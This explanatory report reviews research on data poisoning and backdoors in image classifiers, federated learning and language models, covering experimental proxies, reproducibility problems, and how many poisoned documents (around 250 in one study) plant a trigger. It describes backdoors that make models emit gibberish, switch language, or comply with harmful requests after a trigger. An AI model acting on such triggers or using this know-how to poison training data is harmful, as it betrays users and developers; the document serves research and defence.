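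Even a researcher who planted data and waited might be unable to show that it had any effect. Suppose someone posts hundreds of comments praising an airline, and a model released the following year recommends that airline. The model may have learned this from the comments or from ordinary reviews. The direct test is to retrain the model without the comments, which only its developer could do. Rando and colleagues describe the same problem in research on whether a particular text was in a model's training data. A model can describe much of the plot of a Harry Potter book because it was trained on reviews and Wikipedia, even if it was never trained on the book itself. Retraining the model without one text is impractical.

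A backdoor is easier to attribute to poisoning when its trigger is rare and its response is unusual. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues also trained unpoisoned control models, which never produced the attacker's command. If a commercial model answered an odd string of symbols with a command that fetched a program from a particular stranger's website, the response would be unlikely to be a coincidence.

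### Is a rigorous experiment possible?

Rando and colleagues list seven difficulties in defining, solving and evaluating security problems for language models, and check six research areas against the list. Only poisoning and "unlearning" (making a model forget something) have all seven. Jailbreaks have all but the difficulty of saying exactly what the training data contains, since nobody needs to know that to try out a prompt.

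According to one case study of poisoning, the attacker's goal has become vague. Researchers can measure a backdoor in an image classifier by counting the wrong labels. A backdoor in a language model may be meant to produce misinformation or harmful advice, which is harder to specify and score. Developers also train their models not to behave this way, so the poison has to withstand that training.

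Anwar and colleagues conclude that rigorous poisoning experiments on leading models are "computationally infeasible", because they would require training models from scratch, both to see what the poison does and to establish a clean baseline. The cost of training is most clearly an obstacle for outsiders, since a developer will train its next model anyway. They suggest that developers add harmless dummy poison to their own pretraining data, teaching the model some innocuous mistake, and then check whether the mistake appears. The developer would know exactly what was added, and no outsider would have to tamper with anything. A second, clean training run would still be expensive, but it would be less necessary if no model would make the mistake by chance.

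Rando and colleagues also separate two reasons for doing this research, and want researchers to state which one applies to their paper. One is to find security weaknesses in real systems. Demonstrating such a weakness can be valuable even if the problem is loosely defined, as long as the potential harm is clear and immediate. The other is to advance scientific understanding, for which they recommend narrow, formal problems that let researchers compare methods and measure progress.

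A *self-built environment*, in which researchers assemble the model, dataset and training pipeline themselves, suits scientific work because they can change one thing at a time, such as the amount of clean data, and measure the effect. Results from it are much weaker evidence about whether a stranger could poison a particular company's next model. Souly and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that they did not demonstrate a successful end-to-end attack, because they had not tested whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training.

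### Substitutes for a developer's pipeline

The most direct substitute is a smaller model that researchers train from scratch. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the largest took about nine hours on four computing nodes. At that scale researchers can also train clean baselines and be confident that any difference comes from the poison, but a model hundreds of times larger might respond differently. Hu and colleagues found that their backdoor worked better in larger models, while Graf and colleagues found that post-training removed proportionally more of the planted preference in larger models. The two studies planted different behaviours and trained their models differently, so both results may be right, but they don't show a single trend that could be extrapolated to a leading model.

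Researchers running small experiments also tend to choose behaviours that are easy to measure. In their main experiments, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish, partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests often shows up only after further training. In all these studies the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves, so the results don't show whether an attacker could have done so.

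Researchers can use less compute by resuming training from a public checkpoint, a saved copy of a model partway through its training. Anwar and colleagues proposed this in 2024. Souly and colleagues did it with Pythia, a family of open models whose makers released the code, the intermediate checkpoints and the internal state of the training algorithm. Souly's team took the 6.9-billion-parameter version at the halfway point, after 71,000 batches of data, and trained it for 100 more steps with poisoned examples mixed in. The backdoor switched the model's output from English to German. Because each run was short, the team could vary how many poisoned examples a batch contained and how often poisoned batches appeared.

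They then trained some of the models on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They declined to explain the difference because they had only three such comparisons. The method reproduces a real training procedure on a fairly large model, but only a small part of it. The poison is packed into the 100 steps, which are less than a thousandth of the full run, while a real attacker's documents would probably be scattered across months of training.

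Commercial *fine-tuning* services let customers train an existing model further on their own data. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, sent poisoned datasets to OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. All four learned at least a moderate amount of harmful behaviour from a dataset of harmful questions and answers. However, OpenAI's moderation system detected this in the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini models and disabled them, so the researchers could not include those results in their comparison. Most of the models did not learn a backdoor from a dataset of computer code.

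OpenAI's fine-tuning service lets researchers test a real company's model and some of its defences. Tests there revealed that OpenAI's checks catch some poisoned models after training, which a self-built environment would not have shown. But the customer chooses the entire fine-tuning dataset, so the tests correspond to an attack by a malicious customer or by an outsider who has got into a customer's files. They cannot show what would happen to poison among the web pages that OpenAI collects for pretraining. Customers also don't see how the company trains the model on their data.

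Researchers can also measure exposure to poisoning without putting poison on real websites. Graf and colleagues took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, replaced readers' comments with poison in their own copies, and ran the pages through the text extraction and filters of an openly documented dataset. They estimate a 0.13% chance that content an attacker tries to place on a page reaches the final training set (the *inclusion probability*). The estimate could be too high, because some websites may block automated comments in ways that can't be seen in saved copies. Companies' own crawlers and filters may also give different results.

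Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues used a related method in their web-scale study. They bought expired web domains that image datasets still pointed to. Carlini explained in a talk, also titled *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, that the domains return an error instead of poison and act as a "telescope" for counting downloads. The download counts are good evidence that an attacker could have delivered poison to real users of those datasets. Finding out what the poison would have done to those users' models requires training.

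### MetaPoison on Google Cloud AutoML

One early poisoning study, *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020), included a test on a commercial training system that the researchers had not built and could not inspect. The study used triggerless targeted poisoning with clean labels. The researchers slightly altered some of the dog pictures in an image classifier's training set to make the classifier label a particular photo of a bird as a dog.

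To limit the computation needed to choose the alterations, the researchers approximated the two-level optimisation problem. They simulated only two training steps at a time and calculated how a small change to the poisons would alter how the network classified the bird. Poisons made for one network tended to work only on that network at that stage of training, so they averaged over 24 networks at different stages and restarted each from new random weights after a set period. Making 500 poisons took about six hours on one graphics processor.

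The researchers first tested the poisons on networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, whose training set has 50,000 pictures. They used ten target birds and trained six networks for each. When they altered 1% of the training set, networks with the ResNet20 design labelled the target bird as a dog in 72% of cases. Across all the designs and pairs of classes in this experiment, altering 1% of the pictures succeeded in 40% to 90% of cases. Most of the networks they trained on clean data labelled the target birds correctly.

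Huang and colleagues then used Google Cloud AutoML, a service that trained image classifiers for business customers. The customer uploaded a dataset, set a limit on training time, and chose how fast the finished model should run. Google's system decided everything else, and Google kept the network design and training procedure hidden. The researchers uploaded CIFAR-10, including the dog pictures they had altered using ResNet20, and bought one hour of training on one of Google's computing units (1,000 millinode-hours) for each model. They deployed each finished model on Google's servers and sent it the bird photo.

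They trained 20 models this way, two for each of the ten birds. The attack succeeded more than 15% of the time with as little as 0.5% of the training set (250 pictures) poisoned, and accuracy on other images hardly changed. They also show the output of a model that the service trained on clean CIFAR-10. The success rate is rough, because one success more or less among 20 models changes it by five percentage points. It is also well below the 72% on ResNet20, but part of that difference may come from the smaller share of poisoned images, since success on their own networks also fell sharply when that share dropped from 1% to 0.1%.

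The test shows that this kind of poisoning sometimes works even when the attacker doesn't know the victim's network or training procedure. It was also quick and harmless, because the researchers paid for the models themselves and nobody else used them. But they used a standard research dataset, had all of it while making the poisons, and uploaded the poisons themselves. Huang and colleagues conclude that poisoning is a credible threat to real-world systems. The experiment supports this for the training step, but doesn't show how an outsider would get 250 altered pictures into a company's private dataset.

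### Research code in work on adversarial examples

Researchers who study adversarial examples also rely heavily on classifiers they train themselves. Mądry's group tested its defences on small images of digits and objects, and most later defences exist only as code accompanying a paper. In his talk, Carlini said there were almost no "real" attacks despite about 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning. He thought the field often focused on an attack's potential impact and neglected whether anyone could carry it out.

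Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to test whether language models could break published defences against adversarial images. They searched 612,495 papers from ten years and picked out 211 varied defences with public code. The vast majority would not run after a few hours of work, mostly because of outdated software or missing instructions. They ended up with 51 working implementations, all for standard image collections, and added 24 tidy versions of known defences from a self-study course.

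*AutoAdvExBench* calls its 51 implementations "real-world" code because nobody had cleaned them up for the test. It also warns that research code does not represent production code, which tends to be better documented but can be far larger. Even the step from tidy to untidy research code made a big difference. In the published version, the strongest combination of AI agents broke 87% of the course defences and 37% of the real-world ones. The benchmark did not test commercial products.

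The objection fairly describes most papers. However, a researcher who doubts whether an adversarial example would work on a commercial model can try it, as researchers did in the 2026 test on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, while nobody can test poisoned pretraining data on those models without their developers' help.

Studying poisoning also costs more than studying adversarial examples, by an amount that depends on the size of the model. Carlini and colleagues' agents spent between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, because they only had to attack classifiers that already existed. Poisoning a small image classifier is affordable too, as MetaPoison's six hours of computing show. The gap is very large for language models, because pretraining is so expensive. However, defending a large model against adversarial inputs by changing how it learns also requires training it again, which costs about as much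 as studying poisoning.

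## How far results depend on the experimental set-up

Researchers who train their own victim model also choose its design, its training method, the number of poisoned images and the image to attack. In 2020 and 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested how much these choices contributed to the high success rates in well-known poisoning papers. They rebuilt four attacks on image classifiers under the original conditions, then changed one condition at a time. They found that success rates can depend heavily on details few readers would notice, though stronger attacks have appeared since.

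### Four attacks on image classifiers

Two of the attacks are triggerless. One is feature collision, in which each poison nearly matches the target's features. The other, *convex polytope*, comes from Zhu and colleagues' work on poisons that transfer between models and uses several poisons together:

$$\min_{\{c_j\},\,\{p_j\}} \; \frac{\|f(t) - \sum_j c_j f(p_j)\|_2^2}{\|f(t)\|_2^2} \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_j \ge 0,\;\; \sum_j c_j = 1,\;\; \|p_j - b_j\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

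As before, *f* gives an image's features and *t* is the target. The attacker makes each poison *p<sub>j</sub>* by changing every pixel of an ordinary image *b<sub>j</sub>* by at most ε. The attacker also chooses the weights *c<sub>j</sub>* so that a weighted average of the poisons' features is close to the target's. If the network's last layer puts all the poisons in one class, it also puts every such average in that class. The target therefore doesn't have to resemble any single poison.

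The other two attacks are backdoors whose trigger is a small patch. The *clean-label backdoor*, Turner and colleagues' attack, adds the patch to correctly labelled pictures with an adversarial perturbation. The *hidden-trigger backdoor* keeps the patch out of the training data:

$$p = \arg\min_{x} \; \|f(x) - f(\tilde{t})\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - b\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\tilde{t}$ is a picture from the attacked class with the patch pasted on. The poison looks like an ordinary picture but has the features of a patched one. The attacker shows the patch only when the model is in use.

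### One change at a time

Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials for each main result, each with a randomly chosen network, target and set of images to poison. The original papers used 30 trials for feature collision and 50 for convex polytope, always on the same pretrained networks. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is about nine percentage points with 30 trials and five with 100.

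The table gives success rates in per cent. An asterisk marks a condition that the original set-up already met.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up, reproduced | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Data augmentation and usual training method | 51 | 12 or 19 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4 | 88* | 80 | 18 |
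| Pixel changes of at most 8 levels in 255 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Network design unknown to the attacker | 4 | 16 | 86* | 2 |
| Mirrored target image | 7 | 40 | not tested | not tested |

*Data augmentation* means training on randomly mirrored and cropped copies of the images. Most developers use it because it makes models more accurate. In these experiments, it raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of ResNet-18, a widely used network design, from 87% to 95%. Augmentation probably weakens the attacks because the attacker computes each poison for one exact arrangement of pixels. The victim model in the feature collision baseline was a variant of AlexNet, an older design. It was trained without augmentation and classified only 74% of test images correctly.

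That row of the table combines augmentation with two other changes: rescaling the pixel values, and training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead of Adam, another algorithm for adjusting parameters. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that models trained with SGD are much harder to poison. Their figures support this for convex polytope, which, with augmentation, succeeded in 37% of trials using Adam but only 12% using SGD. (The 12% comes from their appendix; they report 19% in the main text.) Feature collision succeeded more often with SGD (51%) than with Adam (42%), so the choice of algorithm cannot explain that attack's decline.

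The network design mattered even more for feature collision, whose success rate fell from 92% to 4% on ResNet-18. Feature collision and the hidden-trigger backdoor had done well on AlexNet variants that a developer would have been unlikely to choose. An outsider usually doesn't know the victim's design, and without that knowledge three of the four attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time. The clean-label backdoor's success rate stayed at 86% because its original experiments had already made the poisons on one design and tested them on another.

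Whether poisons are clean-label depends on the limit on pixel changes. Some of the original settings allowed such large changes that a picture of a cat became unrecognisable. Under the limit normally used in research on adversarial examples, feature collision and the clean-label backdoor rarely worked, while the success rate of convex polytope fell by only eight percentage points.

Schwarzschild and colleagues couldn't take new photographs of the objects in CIFAR-10, so they mirrored the target image as a crude substitute. Feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time on the mirrored targets.

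Even the patch's appearance affected the results. When the researchers replaced the clean-label backdoor's patch with the other backdoor's, shrunk to the same size, the attack's success rate fell from 86% to 2%.

### Transfer learning on the same data

In *transfer learning*, a developer takes a network trained on one dataset and adapts it to a different task, often because the new task has little data. Feature collision, convex polytope and the hidden-trigger backdoor were introduced as attacks on transfer learning. But in the set-ups that Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced, the network learned from CIFAR-10 in both stages. In the feature collision experiment, it first trained on the whole clean training set and then on the same set with the poisons inserted. This matches a real attack only if the attacker can alter the dataset for the last few passes of training but not before.

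Making an experiment more realistic does not always weaken the attack. The researchers then pretrained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes, before adapting them to CIFAR-10. Success rates were higher than with ResNet-18 networks pretrained on CIFAR-10, rising from 4% to 16% for feature collision, from 18% to 25% for the hidden-trigger backdoor, and from 88% to 100% for convex polytope.

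### A common benchmark

Changing one condition at a time shows how fragile a result is, but it doesn't ensure that different attacks are compared under the same conditions. For example, the convex polytope paper compared an attack with a strict limit on the change to each pixel with a version of feature collision that only penalized large changes.

Schwarzschild and colleagues designed a benchmark that tested every attack on the same 100 random choices of target and base images, with the same pixel limit and patch size. For transfer learning, the victim used 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned, to adapt a network pretrained on CIFAR-100. For training from scratch, the victim used 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned.

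All four attacks did badly in the first preprint's tests. When the victim retrained only the last layer and the attacker had a copy of the rest of the network, convex polytope succeeded in 24% of trials, feature collision in 16%, and the backdoors in 2% to 3%. Against other network designs, none of the four exceeded 5%, although making the poisons on several networks at once raised convex polytope's success rate to 12.5%. When the victim trained from scratch, all four averaged below 3%. The preprint's abstract attributed the impressive results reported for these attacks largely to inconsistent experiments and said that existing methods "fail in realistic settings".

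The version published at the ICML conference in 2021 also covers two newer triggerless attacks. *Bullseye Polytope* refines convex polytope by placing the target's features at the centre of the poisons' features, not just somewhere between them. *Witches' Brew* alters the poisons so that training on them pushes the network's parameters in the same direction as training on the target with the wrong label would.

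Witches' Brew succeeded in 26% of trials on CIFAR-10 with networks trained from scratch, while Bullseye Polytope averaged only 2.3%. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, Bullseye Polytope reached 44% and Witches' Brew 32%, again with networks trained from scratch. The ranking of the two attacks therefore depends on the dataset, although the TinyImageNet figures have standard errors of nine to ten percentage points.

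In this version, Schwarzschild and colleagues wrote only that existing methods may not generalise to realistic settings, and they called the earlier attacks "valuable prototypes". The milder wording fits the evidence better, since Witches' Brew worked on about a quarter of the models trained from scratch.

The benchmark's low success rates also reflect the small number of poisons. When 250 of the 2,500 images were poisons, feature-collision poisons made using several networks succeeded 69% of the time against network architectures the attacker had not used. Schwarzschild and colleagues considered that many poisons unrealistic. They searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and no single source supplied more than 14 of the first 100 pictures.

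### What a larger benchmark added

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collected 20 backdoor attacks and 32 defences in one code base. It evaluated 11,492 attack–defence pairings, using four datasets, four network designs and five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%.

Most experiments pick the images to poison at random, and repeated runs of the same attack often give very different success rates. Wu and colleagues compared random choice with three other rules, such as picking the images that a clean model classified with the least confidence. The choice of rule made a clear difference at a poisoning rate of 1%, but most rules did about equally well at 10%, and none of the three was reliably better than random choice.

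The effect of the network design also depended on the attack. A simple patch worked especially well on VGG19, an older design, while triggers that vary from image to image generally did worse on it than on networks with shortcuts between layers. Testing on a single design can therefore make an attack look stronger or weaker than it is.

Researchers also tend to use exactly the same trigger in training and in testing. Wu and colleagues trained models with a patch in one position and tested them with it in another. On CIFAR-10, a patch in the top right corner still activated a backdoor planted with a patch in the top left, but a patch at the bottom did not. This pattern did not hold on CIFAR-100.

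Researchers have found that a higher poisoning rate can make a backdoor easier for some defences to remove, so the strongest attack without a defence may not be the strongest with one.

A benchmark of this kind lets researchers compare attacks, but it does not make the victim model realistic. Wu and colleagues deliberately used only basic training settings for each model, and their datasets consist of small images.

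### Ideal and practical conditions in federated learning

In *federated learning*, a company trains a shared model on data that stays with its users. In each round, a central server sends the current model to some of the participating devices, called clients. Each client trains the model further on its own data and sends back only the resulting change in the parameters. The server then combines the changes:

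$$\theta_{t} = \theta_{t-1} + \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \, \Delta_{i,t}$$

Here θ<sub>t</sub> is the shared model after round *t*, *K* is the number of clients in the round, Δ<sub>i,t</sub> is client *i*'s change, and the weight *w<sub>i</sub>* is that client's share of the round's data. Google trains the next-word prediction model in its phone keyboard, Gboard, this way. An attacker who controls some clients can poison their data and tamper with the changes they send back, and so has more control than one who can only plant data on the web.

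Experiments on federated learning have often assumed that an attacker controls an unrealistically large share of clients. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) noted that leading attacks assumed control of up to 25% of clients. Gboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker would have needed to control about 250 million phones to reach that share.

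Shejwalkar and colleagues tested attacks that lower general accuracy, with far fewer malicious clients. When 0.1% of clients poisoned their data, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.6% to 85.1%. Tampering with the model changes that clients send back did more damage. With only 0.01% of clients malicious, accuracy on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters sorted by writer, fell from 83.4% to 73.4%. Shejwalkar and colleagues call federated learning highly robust even without a defence, but the ten-point loss on FEMNIST suggests that this is overstated. Their case is stronger for systems with simple defences, such as a cap on the size of each client's change. In most tests of those systems, accuracy fell by less than 1% even when 1% of clients were malicious.

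Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, compared backdoor attacks on federated learning under ideal and practical conditions. They simulated 100 clients, ten of which joined each round, and let the attacker control 1% to 10% of all clients. They tested six attacks on six datasets of images, text and tables, though not every attack suited every kind of data. Under ideal conditions, all clients had similar data, equally fast devices and reliable connections. Under practical conditions, the data differed between clients, slower devices trained for less time, and some model updates never reached the server.

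The researchers measured success as the average over the last tenth of the training rounds, because a single reading at the end can catch a brief peak. Under ideal conditions, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets. Under practical conditions, the results varied widely. The EdgeCase attack, which uses rare kinds of input as its trigger, stayed effective on Texas100, a table of hospital records, while three others did much worse. On Purchase100, a table of shopping histories, one attack had a high success rate at one share of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same share, which its owner would notice. Several attacks still worked well on CIFAR-10 and on two text datasets.

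Chen and colleagues also criticise experiments in which malicious clients join whenever the attacker wants. They calculate that an attacker would have to control 71 of the 100 clients to be 99% sure of having at least four malicious clients among the ten in a round. They also say that an attack lasting five rounds in a row has a 0.001% chance, because a client joins each round with a probability of 10%. That figure applies to one particular client, however. If the attacker controls ten clients, the chance that at least one of them joins in each of five successive rounds is about 13%.

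The study shows that ideal conditions can exaggerate the danger, but not which condition is responsible, because the practical version changed the data, the devices and the connections all at once. That version is also practical only by comparison, since an attacker would need 100 million phones to control 10% of Gboard's clients.

### A backdoor in pieces

The distributed backdoor attack shows how an uncontrolled experiment can mislead a whole line of research. Each malicious client trains on only one piece of the trigger, and the attacker later presents the whole trigger to the finished model. Xie and colleagues, who introduced the attack in 2020, reported that it worked better and lasted longer than having a single attacker use the whole trigger.

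In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested the claim with 10% of clients malicious and the server picking clients at random. On CIFAR-10, the split trigger succeeded 37.8% of the time and an ordinary fixed trigger 58.2%. On FEMNIST, the figures were 0.2% and 65.2%. The split trigger did better when all the attackers joined the same rounds, as in the original experiments. Dao and colleagues conclude that the split trigger depends on this coordination.

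Random selection did not stop every attack. IBA, which optimises its trigger against the shared model, reached 100% on CIFAR-10 and 97.6% on FEMNIST. But part of that success may not come from poisoning. Dao and colleagues observed that optimised triggers fooled the model on up to 60% of CIFAR-10 test images before the poisoning began, so to that extent the triggers were adversarial examples.

Dao and colleagues also found mistakes in published attack code. Most of it added the trigger after rescaling the image for the network, although a real attacker can alter only the original image. The official code for the A3FL attack produced poisoned images with pixel values that no real image could have. After they fixed this, the attack became much less effective.

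Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) identified a more basic problem in *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*. The original experiment compared four attackers, each with a piece of the trigger, with one attacker who had all of it, so it changed the number of attackers as well as the trigger. They reviewed 19 studies of coordinated backdoors and found none that compared a split trigger with a whole one used by the same attackers.

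One study used 875 training runs to make the missing comparison between adding attackers and splitting the trigger among the same attackers. Adding attackers raised the success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the conditions. Splitting the trigger changed it by −16.5 to +18.5 points when the split and unsplit attacks had the same opportunity for tuning. Splitting helped most when the pieces were in the four corners of the image.

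In a partial replication of one of the original experiments, Lian and colleagues measured how much of the backdoor remained after 100 rounds without an attack. Four attackers who each used a piece of the trigger did 8.5 points better than the single attacker, in line with the original claim, but four attackers who each used the whole trigger did 22.8 points better.

Their own set-up could also have misled them. They first set how long malicious clients train to suit the whole trigger, and on small networks the split trigger then trailed by up to 56.1 points. When each attack had its own best setting, the split trigger did at least as well as the whole one. A similar problem might explain the 0.2% that Dao and colleagues measured on FEMNIST, also with a small network.

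### Does a proof of concept have to be realistic?

A defender of the early experiments can reply that they were meant as proofs of concept, not as predictions of what would happen to a company's model. Success under favourable conditions is enough to show that an attack is possible. Before feature collision, a developer might have assumed that correctly labelled images were safe to train on. The experiments showed that this assumption was wrong, and that finding holds even though the victim was an AlexNet variant.

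Later results on the benchmark support this reply. All four of the older attacks failed almost completely against networks trained from scratch, yet Witches' Brew succeeded in about a quarter of trials under the same rules. Bullseye Polytope built on convex polytope, which had built on feature collision. A developer who dismissed feature collision because it needed an unusual victim would have misjudged where the research was heading. An attack may also fail under new conditions only because nobody has adapted it to them.

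But the reply applies only to claims that an attack is possible. A 92% success rate on one network does not estimate the risk to another. Rando and colleagues distinguish research that looks for weaknesses in real systems from research for scientific understanding. The first requires a victim that resembles those systems. The second can use an artificial victim, but it needs a comparison that isolates the cause.

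The split trigger failed that second requirement. Papers on defences adopted it as a standard test, but none of the 15 papers that Lian and colleagues examined checked whether a single piece of the trigger was enough to activate the backdoor. In their own experiments, one piece often was enough. In models trained on the pieces, the best single piece typically achieved 86% of the whole trigger's success rate. Researchers could have checked this by testing each piece on the models they had already trained, without needing a more realistic system.

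## Whether the attacker's budget is a share of the data or a number of examples

Researchers usually state the size of a poisoning attack as a share of the training data. The benchmark by Schwarzschild's team, for example, let the attacker poison 1% of the images, whether that came to 25 or 500. The choice of unit matters more for language models because developers train larger models on more text. An attacker who needs to poison a fixed share of that text must plant more documents for each new generation of models. If a fixed number of documents is enough, the attack gets easier as datasets grow, because larger datasets draw on more places where the attacker could plant them.

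Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule, called Chinchilla-optimal training, is to use about 20 tokens per parameter, though many developers now use far more. *Gaperon* (2025), the report on a family of open French-English models, describes training on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. Zhang, Rando and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the pretraining data. The table converts that share into a number of 1,680-token documents and shows what share of the data 250 such documents would make up.

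| Size of the training set | Documents in a 0.1% share | 250 documents as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens | 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 4 trillion tokens | 2.4 million | 0.00001% |

In the invented spam filter, whether to measure the attacker's budget as a share of the data or a number of examples depends on the attack. Suppose the owner retrains the filter on 100,000 messages instead of 1,000, with every word as common as before. The 15 planted "quillfern" messages still give the trigger a weight of −4, because no other message contains the word. But to get "Winner! Free prize inside" delivered unchanged, the spammer has to outweigh all the genuine messages that contain "winner" or "free". That took at least 34 planted messages in the small training set and takes about 3,350 in the large one. A neural network does not keep a separate count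 for each word, so only experiments can show whether its backdoors follow the same pattern.

### 250 documents in models of four sizes

Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset.

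Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a stretch of randomly chosen tokens. The aim was a model that writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. To detect gibberish, the researchers used *perplexity*, a measure of how unpredictable a text is:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

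Here *p* is the probability that a language model gives each token *t<sub>i</sub>* after reading the ones before it, and *N* is the number of tokens. If every token had a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Random tokens are hard to predict, so gibberish has high perplexity. The researchers let each model continue 300 test texts with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, enough to degrade the text noticeably.

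With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed. With 250 or 500, it worked at every model size and with every amount of clean data tested, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest dataset. The models also learned the backdoor at similar points in training, after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents, and the match was closest in the runs with 500.

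These results rule out a fixed share, because the largest dataset was 43 times the size of the smallest and would have needed 43 times as many poisoned documents. But the results do not show that the number is exactly constant. Souly and colleagues tested nothing between 100 and 250 documents, so the minimum could have more than doubled from the smallest dataset to the largest without their noticing.

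Model size and dataset size also mostly grew together in this experiment. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may have offset any weakening of the attack by the extra clean text. The runs with half and double the usual data separate the effect of dataset size from that of model size, but only over a fourfold range and only for the smaller models.

### What else changes the number

In the experiments on partly trained Pythia models, Souly and colleagues held the model size fixed and varied the share of poisoned data. The backdoor was meant to make a model switch from English to German when it saw a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. In one set of runs, they resumed training for 300 steps with between 0.1% and 5% of the data poisoned. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, whatever the share.

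The distribution of the poisoned examples did matter, because the attack needed more of them in total when they made up a large part of a batch. A model adjusts its parameters once per batch, and the researchers suspect that it needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the backdoor. In another test, they trained on fully poisoned batches, starting from three points in Pythia's original training. Four batches were enough each time, even though the latest starting point came after four times as much clean data as the earliest. But each batch held 1,024 examples, so four batches contained over 4,000 poisoned examples.

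When Pythia was poisoned near the end of its training schedule, further clean training weakened the backdoor, quickly at first and then more slowly. It also made the backdoor more precise. Right after the poisoning, phrases that looked like the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor, but this soon became rare. Poisoning early in training could therefore give the attacker a weaker backdoor that is harder to discover by accident.

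For fine-tuning, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger followed and to refuse them otherwise. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the success rate, even when the amount of harmless data rose from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The pattern was the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. A language-switching backdoor in that model passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. These figures come from one to three runs per setting.

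Souly and colleagues also searched for simple formulas that fit their results. Under their formula for language switching in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a dataset a hundred times larger requires only about five more poisoned examples for the same success rate. The formula is at best a rough guide, because it implies that 32 to 37 examples are enough for 80% success, which is fewer than the actual runs needed. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit about as well.

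The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, mattered much more than the amount of clean data. Raising it sixteenfold in GPT-3.5 Turbo reduced the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. An outside attacker does not choose the learning rate and usually does not know it.

### How far the figure of 250 extends

The figure of 250 documents comes from an experiment with a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, which is harmless and unusually easy to measure. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that producing gibberish is very different from reading a system's memory or stealing data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than leading ones. It concludes that the experiment makes this kind of poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could plant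 a complex behaviour in a leading model.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show an end-to-end attack. In a small test of post-training, they trained the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. An attacker would also have to get the poisoned documents into the training data. At the inclusion probability of 0.13% that Graf's team estimated, getting 250 documents included would take about 190,000 attempts.

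Later experiments mostly confirm that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed varies. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, fine-tuned models to answer harmful requests with the single word "Sure" when the request was followed by a trigger word. Some of the models then went on to give harmful answers, although the training data contained none. The attack became reliable at about 50 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, for models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

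In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a harder behaviour, in which an agent takes a harmful action alongside the one the user requested. Across 161 training runs, the backdoor was never reliable with fewer than 750 poisoned examples and was usually reliable with about 1,000 or more. The poisoned share of the data again made no consistent difference, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random starting conditions had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

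The *Gaperon* models provide evidence from much larger datasets. Their developers planted two language-switching triggers during pretraining, with 25,600 poisoned examples for each. The models had 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, all trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, and they switched language in 90% to 99% of tests. So a fixed number of examples still works when spread through trillions of tokens, but the number was about a hundred times 250, and the developers did not try a smaller one. The replication is also not fully independent, since members of Souly's team supplied the poisoned data.

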